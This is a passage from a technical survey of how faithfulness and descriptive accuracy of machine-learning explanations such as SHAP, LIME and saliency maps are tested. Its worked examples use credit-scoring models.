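The usual test of a surrogate is how often its output matches the model's. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022) measures this rate on a test set.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) extend the idea to other kinds of explanation in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. In their example, a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency is the probability that another photograph with the same explanation gets the same label. Their version of sufficiency is the probability that any other photograph with a zebra in it gets that label, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree. Both probabilities refer to inputs that occur in practice, so the tester does not have to create artificial ones.

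For a surrogate decision tree, the two measures are equal. Suppose the bank's model refuses 90% of the applicants in the group at the end of one branch. A tree that predicts "refuse" for the whole group agrees with the model 90% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues instead draw two applicants from the group and check whether the model treats them alike, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. They prove that the error on their measure, here 18%, is between one and two times the error of the best single prediction, here 10%.

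A perfect consistency score may be little evidence that an explanation is accurate. SHAP always scores perfectly because its numbers for each input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output. Two inputs with the same numbers must therefore have the same output, and this would also be true of invented numbers with the right total. If every applicant gets a unique explanation, the tester has no matching cases to compare.

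The score also depends on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an explanation of an animal recogniser can leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia. A bank that starts lending in a new country would similarly have to test its explanations again. Even a surrogate whose outputs closely match the model's can use different features, as Rudin objects.

### Scrambling the model

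Another kind of test alters the model. If an explanation reflects what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. In the *parameter randomisation test*, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the *data randomisation test*, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

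Gradient maps changed as they should, and so did those of GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in any picture without using a model. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original, but the outline of a bird stayed visible, so a person comparing the pictures could have missed the change.

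Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation method. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that random noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Ranking methods by their scores therefore favours noisy ones.

A poor score does not necessarily mean that a map is unfaithful. Binder and colleagues randomised only the upper layers of a network and found that features such as the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant, because the lower layers already did not respond to them. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer, and their outputs remained similar after the researchers randomised that layer.

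When Binder and colleagues blurred image regions and measured the effect on the model's output, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, even though it fails the randomisation test. This may be because most image classifiers rely on outlines, so a method that always highlights them will often be right by luck. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the randomisation results also depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label. The tests give good reason to distrust a method whose maps never change, but they don't rank the other methods reliably.

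### Cases with a known answer

For those two-object pictures, the researchers knew that a true explanation map should highlight whichever object the model had learned to name, the digit or the shape.

A readable model provides a known answer more directly. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested four fidelity metrics on explanations taken straight from decision trees, whose fidelity was certain. A sound metric should give such explanations very good scores. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, quote the study's conclusion that the metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

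Words that people have marked as evidence are not a known answer of this kind, because the model may have relied on other words. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with the marked words separately, as a test of plausibility. In one of their data sets, the task was to read reports of clinical trials and state whether a treatment had worked. Attention weights scored 0.506 out of 1 for agreement with the marked passages, and random weights scored 0.014. But attention weights did no better than random weights on comprehensiveness (−0.002 against −0.001). The model was poor at this task, which may have left little for any explanation to find. Still, an assessor who checked only the marked passages would have thought the attention weights far better than chance.

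### Unnatural inputs

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the score falls, it may be because important pixels are missing or because the picture is so unusual.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the choice of filling matters. They calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, replacing pixels with noise, a single colour, a local average and several other fillings. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the filling. Rankings by insertion were more stable, but only because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the model's training data. A method may therefore score well mainly by making the image look normal soonest. The fillings also did not reliably remove information, since the model confidently recognised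 objects in most of the images that contained nothing but filling.

Picard and colleagues found that existing fillings either removed information or kept the image fairly natural, but not both. They propose generating a special filling for each model, which improves the trade-off. Hooker and others instead retrained the model on altered images, so that such images would no longer be unlike its training data. But this tests the retrained model rather than the original.

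Some of the instability would remain even if every input looked natural. Picard and colleagues prove that the best explanation depends on the filling even for a simple weighted sum. Suppose that a credit model calculates risk as

2 × missed payments + 1 × credit cards

for an applicant with one missed payment and five cards. Setting the missed payments to zero lowers the risk by 2, and setting the cards to zero lowers it by 5, so the cards matter more. Adding one to each feature instead raises the risk by 2 for the missed payment and by 1 for the card, so missed payments matter more. Both results are correct, and anyone can check them against the formula.

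### Redundant features and rigged scores

Removing one feature at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a model adds a penalty if an applicant has either a court judgment or an earlier default, and this applicant has both. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty. Each feature scores zero, although together they caused the refusal. If the penalty applied only to people with both, removing either one would cancel it, and the test would count the full penalty twice.

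Removing features in groups reveals both patterns. But the number of possible groups doubles with every extra feature and passes a million at 20 features, so a tester can usually try only a sample of them.

A developer can also rig the tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gave a model an extra component that detects whether the test has altered a text. The combined system can then change its output only on altered texts. On the clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.16 to 0.66, and that of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's accuracy score on the real task stayed at 58.2. Random explanations of the rigged model scored about four times as high as LIME's explanations of the original model. An auditor should therefore not rely on a supplier's own faithfulness scores, and should use altered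 inputs that resemble real cases, because these are harder to detect.

### Three choices in every metric

Shanklin and colleagues offer a general account of why these metrics give different results. They show that each metric combines three choices. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The *assessment* states which response counts in the explanation's favour. The *aggregation* turns the assessments into one score. In their notation,

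Faith(e) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

where e is the explanation, ν generates the comparisons ω, ℓ assesses the model's response to each one, and 𝒜 aggregates. They rewrite eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations:

| Metric | Comparison | Good result | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input after a chosen change | Attribution predicts the change in score | Average |
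| Faithfulness correlation | Random group of features replaced | Groups with larger weights cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected reasons removed | Large drop | Average |
| Area over the perturbation curve | More and more top features altered | Large drops | Average |
| Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top features | Large change in either direction | Average |
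| Sufficiency | Only the selected reasons kept | High score | Average |
| Insertion | More and more top features restored | High scores | Average |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | Small change | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They construct a model with four features whose score is 20 when all four are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three attributions compete to explain it, and the two features with the largest weights serve as the selected reasons:

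| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The attribution that perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own has the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model isn't especially odd, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

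According to Shanklin and colleagues, faithfulness means accuracy, and a statement needs a definite meaning before anyone can check its accuracy. Explanations often lack one. If a bank lists "debts and missed payments" as reasons, a reader may take this to mean that the refusal depended on them, which a comprehensiveness test checks, or that they were enough for a refusal, which a sufficiency test checks. A list of weights could be a prediction of how far the score will move, a ranking, or just a way to pick the top few features. The purpose of the explanation has to determine which meaning is right, because the word "faithful" does not. Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants.

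### Unclear meanings or unreliable metrics

Other researchers treat the disagreement as a sign that the metrics measure badly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises experiments by Tomsett and others in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with each other. The method that ranked first on one metric often ranked last on another, and some results depended on settings that the metrics' inventors had not documented. The paper advises testers to use several different metrics and report where they disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found a similar problem with explanations written by language models. Two faithfulness metrics gave opposite results on an average of 48% of the questions in one data set.

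To find out which metrics deserve more confidence, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduces *diagnosticity*:

D(F) = P( metric F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v )

Since nobody knows the true reasons for a model's predictions, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) used random explanations as the less faithful ones. It reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness were better than the other metrics at identifying them. However, these two metrics ranked A and B in opposite orders. A metric can therefore separate random explanations from informed ones without showing which of two informed explanations is more faithful.

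Each view is right about some of the evidence. In the credit formula with two weights, setting a feature to zero and adding one to it measure different things, so more careful measurement would never make the results agree. But a difference in meaning cannot justify a score that depends on an undocumented setting, or one that comes mostly from images unlike any the model will receive. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement value may be a difference in meaning or a measurement problem, depending on the case.

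The decision-tree experiment could also fit both views. A tree may check a feature on the way to its decision even if the other branch leads to the same decision. That feature belongs in a true account of the tree's path, but removing it doesn't change the output. A metric based on removal would then give a true explanation a low score. This could mean that the metric is unreliable, or that it tests something the explanation was never meant to express.

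Shanklin and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the metrics share a single concept of faithfulness. Their framework admits only metrics that compare a model's outputs, so those metrics were bound to share a standard. They mention a rival concept, under which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. Anyone who holds that view would regard all eight metrics as indirect evidence at best.

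### What an attribution cannot show

Some uses of attributions have mathematical limits, however carefully anyone tests them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a person can infer from an attribution about how the model would respond to a change in one feature. Its theorem covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and an average or reference output. Second, if the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's effect.

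Suppose a bank's model uses only income, its average risk estimate is 10%, and its estimate for an applicant who earns £30,000 is 30%. SHAP must attribute the whole 20-point difference to income. It does this whether the estimated risk falls or rises as income increases from £30,000, provided the average is still 10%. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the SHAP value whether a slightly higher income would help.

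Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens with any model flexible enough to take almost any shape away from the input in question, as neural networks are. They state the result in terms of a rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the model has some property, such as responding to a feature. Sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed chance of detecting the property when it is present, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of not reporting it when it is absent. The theorem is

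specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that always has at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will therefore, for some models, have at least an 80% chance of reporting an effect that does not exist, which is no better than random guessing.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanation methods might work better on models trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They checked whether SHAP and integrated gradients could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the feature had much effect on the output. Both methods did little better than chance. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method beat chance by much on images.

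SHAP's numbers still correctly divide the gap between the average and the actual output according to SHAP's rules. But some researchers misread them as predictions about what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the results. The theorem thus supports the view that a test must start from what the reader takes the explanation to mean. To learn how changing a feature affects the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend skipping the attribution and running the model many times with different values of that feature.

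*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely correlated features can be faithful to the model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and avoid ties all at once. In its example, a bank trains a credit model 20 times with different random starting points. SHAP ranks income first in about half of the models and the debt-to-income ratio first in the other half. Averaging over many models gives a stable result, but only by ranking the two features as equal.

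How much it matters that a retrained model might have had a different reason depends on the reader. A refused applicant needs the reason that the bank's actual model used, so the possibility of another should not concern them. A researcher who wants to know whether income or debt generally matters more should accept that the two are tied.

### Choosing a test

An assessor can begin by writing down what the reader will take the explanation to mean, and then choose a test of that statement. For a loan refusal that mentions the applicant's debts, the options include:

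| What the reader takes it to mean | Test |
|---|---|
| The refusal depended on the debts | Replace them with the debts of similar applicants whom the model approved, and see whether the risk falls |
| The debts were enough for a refusal | Keep them, take the other details from a range of real applicants, and see whether the refusals continue |
| The debts added 12 points to the risk | Compare the attribution's predictions with the actual changes when groups of features change |
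| Smaller debts would help | Reduce the debts by an amount the applicant could repay, and run the model again |
| The model refuses most people with such debts | Count how many of them it refuses |

Taking replacement values from real applicants keeps each value realistic, though the combination may still be unrealistic. The assessor should try several sets of values. If debts are a main reason for the decision with some sets but not with others, the bank has to decide which comparison to use in its explanation and tell the applicant.

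## Descriptive accuracy and how to test it

Two models can produce the same outputs in different ways, so an explanation may match a model's behaviour in every test and still misdescribe how the model works. A requirement of descriptive accuracy would rule out such an explanation.

Murdoch and colleagues define descriptive accuracy by how objectively an explanation method captures the "relationships learned" by a model, and they consider it very hard to measure. They suggest generating data from a known process, training a model until it predicts new data almost perfectly, and checking whether the explanations recover the process. This tests a method on artificial data, so it doesn't test a bank's explanations of its own decisions. Murdoch and colleagues add that descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy when someone audits a model for fairness.

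Albini and colleagues turn the definition into three conditions that a tester can check for a single explanation: naive, dialectical and structural descriptive accuracy.

### Three formal versions

The conditions apply to a *probabilistic classifier*, a model that gives a probability to each possible answer. Let x be the input, ω the model's answer, and P(ω | x) the probability it gives to that answer. Each feature can take only a limited number of values, so Albini and colleagues sort continuous features, such as income, into bands. They reduce an explanation to the features it lists and whether each counts for or against the answer, ignoring the size of the weights.

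The *naive* version requires that for every feature i the explanation names,

P(ω | x′) ≠ P(ω | x) for at least one input x′ that differs from x only in feature i

In other words, at least one change to the named feature alone must change the probability.

The *dialectical* version is for explanations that separate supporting features from opposing ones. For every input x′ that differs from x only in feature i, it requires

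P(ω | x′) < P(ω | x) if i is a supporting feature

P(ω | x′) > P(ω | x) if i is an opposing feature

Every change to a supporting feature must lower the probability, and every change to an opposing feature must raise it. The name reflects the idea's origin in argumentation theory, which studies how arguments support and attack one another.

The *structural* version is for models that consist of several known steps. The structural description, SD, lists the direct links in the model, meaning which variable feeds into which. If R is the set of links that the explanation shows, the requirement is

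R ⊆ SD

so the explanation may use only links that the model contains.

An explanation that passes the dialectical version also passes the naive one, because a feature that changes the probability whenever its value changes does so at least once. An explanation can pass the naive version but fail the dialectical one if it names a relevant feature but gives it the wrong sign. The structural version neither implies the other two nor follows from them.

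### A worked example

Albini and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a small economic model. It has four features, each either + or −: a company's share price trend (s), a currency devaluation (d), a healthy housing market (h) and negative news (n). The model first uses d, h and n to predict a drop in consumer confidence (c):

| d | h | n | Probability that c is + |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 0.60 |
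| + | + | − | 0.35 |
| + | − | + | 1 |
| + | − | − | 0.60 |
| − | + | + | 0.60 |
| − | + | − | 0 |
| − | − | + | 1 |
| − | − | − | 0.35 |

It then uses s and the more probable value of c to predict a "problematic external event" (e):

| s | c | Probability that e is + |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | 0.60 |
| + | − | 0 |
| − | + | 1 |
| − | − | 0.35 |

In the case to explain, all four features are +. The model predicts that c is +, and then that e is + with a probability of 0.60. This table compares SHAP's weights with the effect of changing each feature alone:

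| Feature | SHAP weight for e | Probability that e is + after the change |
|---|---|---|
| s | −0.20 | 1 |
| d | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| h | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| n | 0.25 | 0 |

SHAP presents the devaluation as a weak reason for the event, but changing d alone has no effect, so the explanation fails the naive version and therefore also the dialectical one. Albini and colleagues' text mistakenly gives the unchanged probability as 1, while their table has 0.60. SHAP's weights also fit 0.60, because they add up to 0.03, the gap between 0.60 and the model's average of 0.57 over all 16 inputs. The explanation fails in the same way for the housing market.

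The weight of 0.03 is not a calculation error. The devaluation can affect e only when h and n are both −, and here both are +. But SHAP averages over the orders in which it could take the features into account, and in some of them d comes before h and n, when the method still treats those two as unknown. Taking d into account then raises the expected probability by 0.078 if d comes first and by 0.075 if only s has come before it. SHAP's formula gives these two situations weights of 1/4 and 1/12, so the result is

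0.078 × 1/4 + 0.075 × 1/12 = 0.026

or 0.03 after rounding. The number correctly reports a share of an average. It becomes false when a reader takes it to mean that the devaluation made a difference in this case.

SHAP's explanation also fails the structural version. It connects all four features directly to e, but in the model only s links directly to e, while the others act through c. An explanation that named only n as supporting e and s as opposing it would pass the naive and dialectical versions but fail the structural one.

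### An explanation that passes by design

Albini and colleagues propose a method that satisfies all three conditions, the *dialectically accurate relational explanation* (DARX). For each link in the structural description, it tries every other value of the variable where the link starts. DARX shows the link as support if the probability of the predicted value at the other end always falls, and as opposition if it always rises. Otherwise it leaves the link out.

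In the economic example, the DARX shows that negative news supports the drop in confidence and the healthy housing market opposes it. It also shows that the drop in confidence supports the external event, which the share price trend opposes. The DARX does not include the devaluation.

The method is cheap because it changes only one variable at a time. If one prediction takes time t and variable i has |Ωᵢ| possible values, the time needed grows no faster than

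t × Σ |Ωᵢ|

With 30 variables of four values each, the explanation would require about 120 predictions. A single prediction took between 3 microseconds and 436 milliseconds in Albini and colleagues' experiments, so the explanation would take from under a millisecond to about 52 seconds.

A DARX can still mislead someone who follows a chain of its arrows. In the example, the healthy housing market opposes the drop in confidence, which supports the external event. Both links are accurate, but a reader who combines them would wrongly conclude that an unhealthy housing market makes the event more likely. The event's probability would stay at 0.60, because the model already predicted a drop in confidence and passes on only that prediction, not how certain it is. The same could happen at a bank whose model first sorts applicants into risk classes. An applicant might reduce their debts because the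 explanation seemed to show that this would help, and still stay in the same class.

### How often LIME and SHAP fail

Albini and colleagues explained 100 inputs from each of seven data sets and counted how many of the reasons given by SHAP and LIME broke each condition. The models were Bayesian classifiers, which calculate with conditional probabilities, and chains of decision trees:

| Data set | Type of model | SHAP: naive | SHAP: structural | SHAP: dialectical | LIME: naive | LIME: structural | LIME: dialectical |
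|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | Bayesian | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| German | Bayesian | 0% | 0% | 55% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| California | Bayesian | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Insurance | Bayesian chain | 0% | 67% | 79% | 60% | 89% | 93% |
| Child | Bayesian chain | 0% | 71% | 75% | 64% | 90% | 91% |
| HELOC | Chain of trees | 52% | 100% | 94% | 62% | 100% | 98% |
| LendingClub | Chain of trees | 16% | 100% | 94% | 73% | 100% | 99% |

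SHAP violates the naive version of descriptive accuracy on the HELOC and LendingClub data sets, although Albini and colleagues comment that LIME often violates it and SHAP does not. Their comment holds for the first five data sets. HELOC and LendingClub both contain credit data, so SHAP fails on the kind of decision for which an applicant needs a reason.

The percentages exaggerate the problem because they count every feature with a nonzero weight equally as a reason, even irrelevant features with negligible weights. In the economic example, half of SHAP's reasons break the naive version, but their weights are small compared with those of s and n.

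The structural failures partly reflect how Albini and colleagues translate a list of features into links. They treat "income contributed to the refusal" as a claim that income is directly linked to the decision, although most readers would understand it to include indirect influence. Under the direct-link interpretation, SHAP and LIME fail every time in the chains of trees. They cannot fail in the first three models, because every feature there has a direct link to the answer.

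To remove these structural failures, Albini and colleagues also applied SHAP and LIME separately to each link in a model, so that every link shown was real. Many reasons still broke the dialectical version. For SHAP, the share that did so fell from 75% to 21% on the Child data, but only from 94% to 78% on HELOC. In the economic example, this variant of SHAP passes the structural version but fails the naive one, because it gives the link from d to c a weight of 0.04 even though changing d does not affect the probability of c.

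DARX would score 0% everywhere by definition, so this is not an experimental result. The test also counts only false reasons, not missing ones. DARX omits links that have no consistent effect, and the 78% rate suggests that this could remove most of the links SHAP would show for HELOC, though some of them would remain with the opposite sign.

### What the user study tested

Albini and colleagues also tested whether the dialectical version matches what people expect. They recruited 72 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 40 who passed attention checks. Participants saw diagrams explaining a model that recommends a control mode for a space shuttle. In one diagram, the model gave automatic control a probability of 0.979. Green arrows with a plus sign showed supporting features, such as aspects of the wind or the sky, and red arrows with a minus sign showed opposing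 ones.

In each of six questions, the researchers added an arrow and asked whether the probability would rise, fall or stay the same. Participants mostly said that a green arrow would raise it and a red arrow would lower it, a pattern very unlikely to arise by chance (p far below 0.001). Those who answered more consistently were more likely to give these answers.

The result suggests that readers treat the sign of a reason as a prediction about direction. This matters because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a SHAP value cannot reliably predict which way the output will move if the feature changes. However, the plus and minus signs made the expected answers fairly obvious, and the question was about adding an arrow to a diagram, whereas the dialectical version concerns changing a feature's value.

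Albini and colleagues present descriptive accuracy as a requirement for trust and fairness, but their study measured neither. Participants did not compare DARX with SHAP or LIME, discover that an explanation was false, or use an explanation to make a decision. The example of the patient who tries to lower an irrelevant blood value is therefore an argument without experimental support.

### Middle values and double causes

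The dialectical version excludes some reasons that most people would accept. Suppose that a bank's model refuses an applicant who earns £30,000, and that its probability of refusal depends on income as follows:

| Income | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Under £25,000 | 80% |
| £25,000 to £40,000 | 60% |
| Over £40,000 | 20% |

A higher income would lower the probability of refusal, and a lower income would raise it. Income therefore counts as neither supporting nor opposing the refusal, and a DARX would omit it. Yet the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that they would probably have got the loan with an income over £40,000. When increasing a feature always moves the probability in the same direction, only the feature's lowest and highest values can count as supporting or opposing the decision.

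Such cases may account for many of the failures in the experiments. On the German data, none of SHAP's reasons violated the naive version, so all the features it named could affect the answer. But more than half of the reasons violated the dialectical version. Some of these may have had the wrong sign, and others may have involved middle values.

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI*, examine a related condition called *reinforcement*. Increasing a supporting feature must raise the probability and decreasing it must lower it, with the reverse for an opposing feature. A middle income meets this condition, but blood pressure does not if both high and low values indicate a health risk. The dialectical version handles normal blood pressure better. Any change from normal raises the risk, so a normal reading can count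 as a reason against a high-risk prediction.

Neither condition works when there are two causes and either is enough on its own, such as a court judgment and an earlier default. Suppose the probability of refusal is 0.9 for an applicant with one or both and 0.1 for an applicant with neither, and this applicant has both. Removing only one leaves the probability at 0.9, so the naive version does not allow the explanation to name either.

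SHAP does better here. If the baseline is an applicant with neither problem, the first problem added raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each problem a weight of 0.4. These weights show that both problems were involved, but not that either alone would have been enough.

The DARX for this applicant would be empty, and an empty explanation passes all three versions because it contains no reason that could be false. Potyka and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement and conclude that a correctness condition needs to be paired with a completeness condition. Albini and colleagues considered requiring omitted features to be irrelevant but decided against it because an explanation may reasonably leave out minor influences. A threshold would solve that problem. For example, a bank could be allowed to omit features only if changing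 all of them together would move the probability by less than five percentage points.

Potyka and colleagues suggest letting explanations name joint causes. "The court judgment or the default" would then count as one reason, and removing it would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. However, such combinations can be hard to find.

### Models with the same outputs

When a tester applies the naive and dialectical versions to input features, the result depends only on the model's probabilities, so anyone who can run the model can carry out these tests. Albini and colleagues state that a formal notion of descriptive accuracy cannot be completely independent of the type of model, because it concerns the model's internal operation. By that standard, these two versions test behaviour and are closely related to tests that remove or change features.

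Only the structural version uses information about the model's internals, and it records only which variables feed into which, not how the model combines them. An explanation with every sign reversed would therefore pass. Many neural networks also have no intermediate steps with a known meaning. If the structural description connects every input directly to the output, any list of features passes. Albini and colleagues suggest extracting a causal structure from such networks, but a tester would then have to check that structure too.

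Descriptive accuracy also conflicts with *implementation invariance*, a principle that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017. Under this principle, two networks that give the same output for every input should have the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution divides the credit for an output among the input features, which does not depend on how a network is built. Albini and colleagues call the principle "partly questionable" because internal differences can matter, for example to a developer looking for a fault. They also think two different classifiers are unlikely to agree on every input.

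Suppose two credit models produce the same output for every applicant. One has a separate penalty for each university, while the other estimates an applicant's gender from their university and penalises those it classifies as women. A feature attribution can correctly attribute both models' outputs to the university. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model sorts applicants by gender needs a different explanation for each.

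Implementation invariance is therefore a reasonable requirement for explanations of how outputs depend on inputs, but not for explanations of the steps in between. Nauta and colleagues report a compromise by Atanasova and others, who expect separately trained models of the same design to have the same explanation only if they follow the same reasoning path. That condition is compatible with descriptive accuracy, but checking it requires knowing the reasoning path. The naive and dialectical versions cannot identify that path because they give the same result for both credit models.

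### Proofs about the model

Other formal work avoids some of these problems. One line of research, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) surveys, translates a model into logical formulas and uses software to prove statements about it. A typical explanation is a set S of features that is sufficient for the answer:

if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x′) = f(x)

Here f(x) is the model's answer, and S must no longer guarantee that answer if any feature is removed from it. The applicant with a court judgment and an earlier default has two such explanations, because either one alone guarantees a refusal. This definition therefore captures the double cause that the naive version excludes.

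The proof covers every possible combination of the other features, so nobody has to choose replacement values or worry that a sample missed an exception. But some of these combinations may never occur among real applicants, and accounting for them can make an explanation longer than the reader needs.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* also discusses the feature membership problem, which is to decide whether a given feature appears in any explanation of an output. An auditor could ask this about gender. For models whose explanations a computer can find quickly, the problem is in the class NP, so a positive answer can be checked quickly but may take a long time to find. For high-risk uses, the survey also proposes certifying the explanation software with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

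Such a proof needs complete access to the model, but the resulting explanation is still about outputs. Two models that always give the same output for the same input have the same sufficient sets, so the logic-based method would not distinguish the bank model that estimates gender from the one that does not.

### Intervening inside the model

*Causal abstraction*, which Geiger and others applied to neural networks in 2021, directly tests claims about a network's internal steps. The tester writes the claimed steps as a simple causal model and states which part of the network is supposed to carry out each step. The tester then changes each part and checks whether the output changes as the causal model predicts.

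Suppose, according to an explanation, a credit network adds up an applicant's monthly payments and refuses anyone whose payments exceed half their income. Applicant 1 earns £2,000 a month and has payments of £800, so the network approves the loan. Applicant 2 has payments of £1,800. The tester runs the network on both and copies the internal values that supposedly represent total payments from the second run into the first. If the explanation is right, the network should now treat applicant 1 as someone with payments of £1,800 and refuse the loan. The tester repeats this with many pairs and records how often the network's decision matches the explanation's prediction.

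This test could distinguish the two university models. If one estimates gender, replacing that estimate should change its decisions in a predictable way, and the other model should have no part that works like this. But the tester needs access to the network's internals and has to find the part that holds the estimate. A very flexible search may find a match in a network that does not use the claimed steps, because the search method does the calculation itself. The tester should therefore limit the search in advance and also try it on a network with random weights.

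Researchers at Imperial College London have also moved towards explaining the internals of networks. Potyka and colleagues note that a graph of supporting and attacking arguments can represent many simple neural networks exactly, but such a graph is no easier to understand than the network itself. In 2023, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni reduced this problem with SpArX, a method that merges internal units that behave alike and turns the smaller network into a graph. The result is again an approximation, but it preserves some of the original network's structure as well as its outputs.

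### Correct about the model or about the world

In 2026 researchers were still arguing over what a correct explanation is. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) makes correctness part of the definition. It counts information as an explanation only if it is "provably correct" and measurably helps its intended reader to understand. Under this definition, a bank's false account of a refusal would not be an explanation. To prove that its account was correct, the bank would first have to say which kind of correctness it meant.

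To address that gap, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that current methods do not solve well-defined problems, and that researchers should define the problem before designing a method for it. Their main evidence is that popular methods systematically give importance to features that are independent of what the model predicts. In the earlier paper *Position*, Haufe argues that popular faithfulness metrics encourage this.

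A feature of this kind can still be essential to a model. Suppose that only basic pay affects whether people repay, but the bank records total pay and a travel allowance. The allowance is unrelated to both basic pay and repayment. A good model will subtract the allowance from total pay to recover basic pay, which is £28,000 for an applicant with total pay of £32,000 and an allowance of £4,000. Statisticians call the allowance a *suppressor variable*, because it removes irrelevant variation from another feature.

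Changing the recorded allowance alone changes the model's estimate, so an explanation that names the allowance passes the naive version of the test. By Haufe and colleagues' standard, giving the allowance importance is a mistake, because it contains no information about repayment. The applicant needs an explanation that names it, since an error in that record could have caused the refusal. An economist who wants to know what predicts default needs one that leaves it out. Descriptive accuracy is therefore the right standard for questions about the model but not for questions about the world, which supports Haufe and colleagues' conclusion that correctness has to be defined separately for each use.

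### Whether researchers have neglected it

Albini and colleagues write that the literature has overlooked descriptive accuracy. Whether they are right depends on how descriptive accuracy relates to faithfulness, which researchers have studied extensively. Nauta and colleagues equate the two, describing their criterion of correctness as the descriptive accuracy of the explanation and citing Murdoch and colleagues for the term. On this reading, the many metrics for faithfulness also measure descriptive accuracy, so the literature has not overlooked it.

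Albini and colleagues instead connect faithfulness with predictive accuracy, arguing that both concern inputs and outputs, while descriptive accuracy concerns a model's inner workings. But they describe predictive accuracy as a property of an explanation's predictions, whereas Murdoch and colleagues use the term for a property of the model itself. That property is fixed once the model has been trained, so a researcher explaining a finished model has to consider only descriptive accuracy and relevancy. Under Murdoch and colleagues' definition, how well a surrogate imitates a black box must therefore belong to descriptive accuracy, as Nauta and colleagues assume.

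The original definition does not say whether the "relationships learned" include the steps by which a model reaches its output. The proposed test of explanations on data from a known process concerns the relationship between inputs and outputs. But Murdoch and colleagues attribute very high descriptive accuracy to models whose entire decision-making process a person can simulate, which suggests that the steps matter too. Albini and colleagues' requirement is therefore narrower than the original, and the claim of neglect is more plausible for the narrower version.

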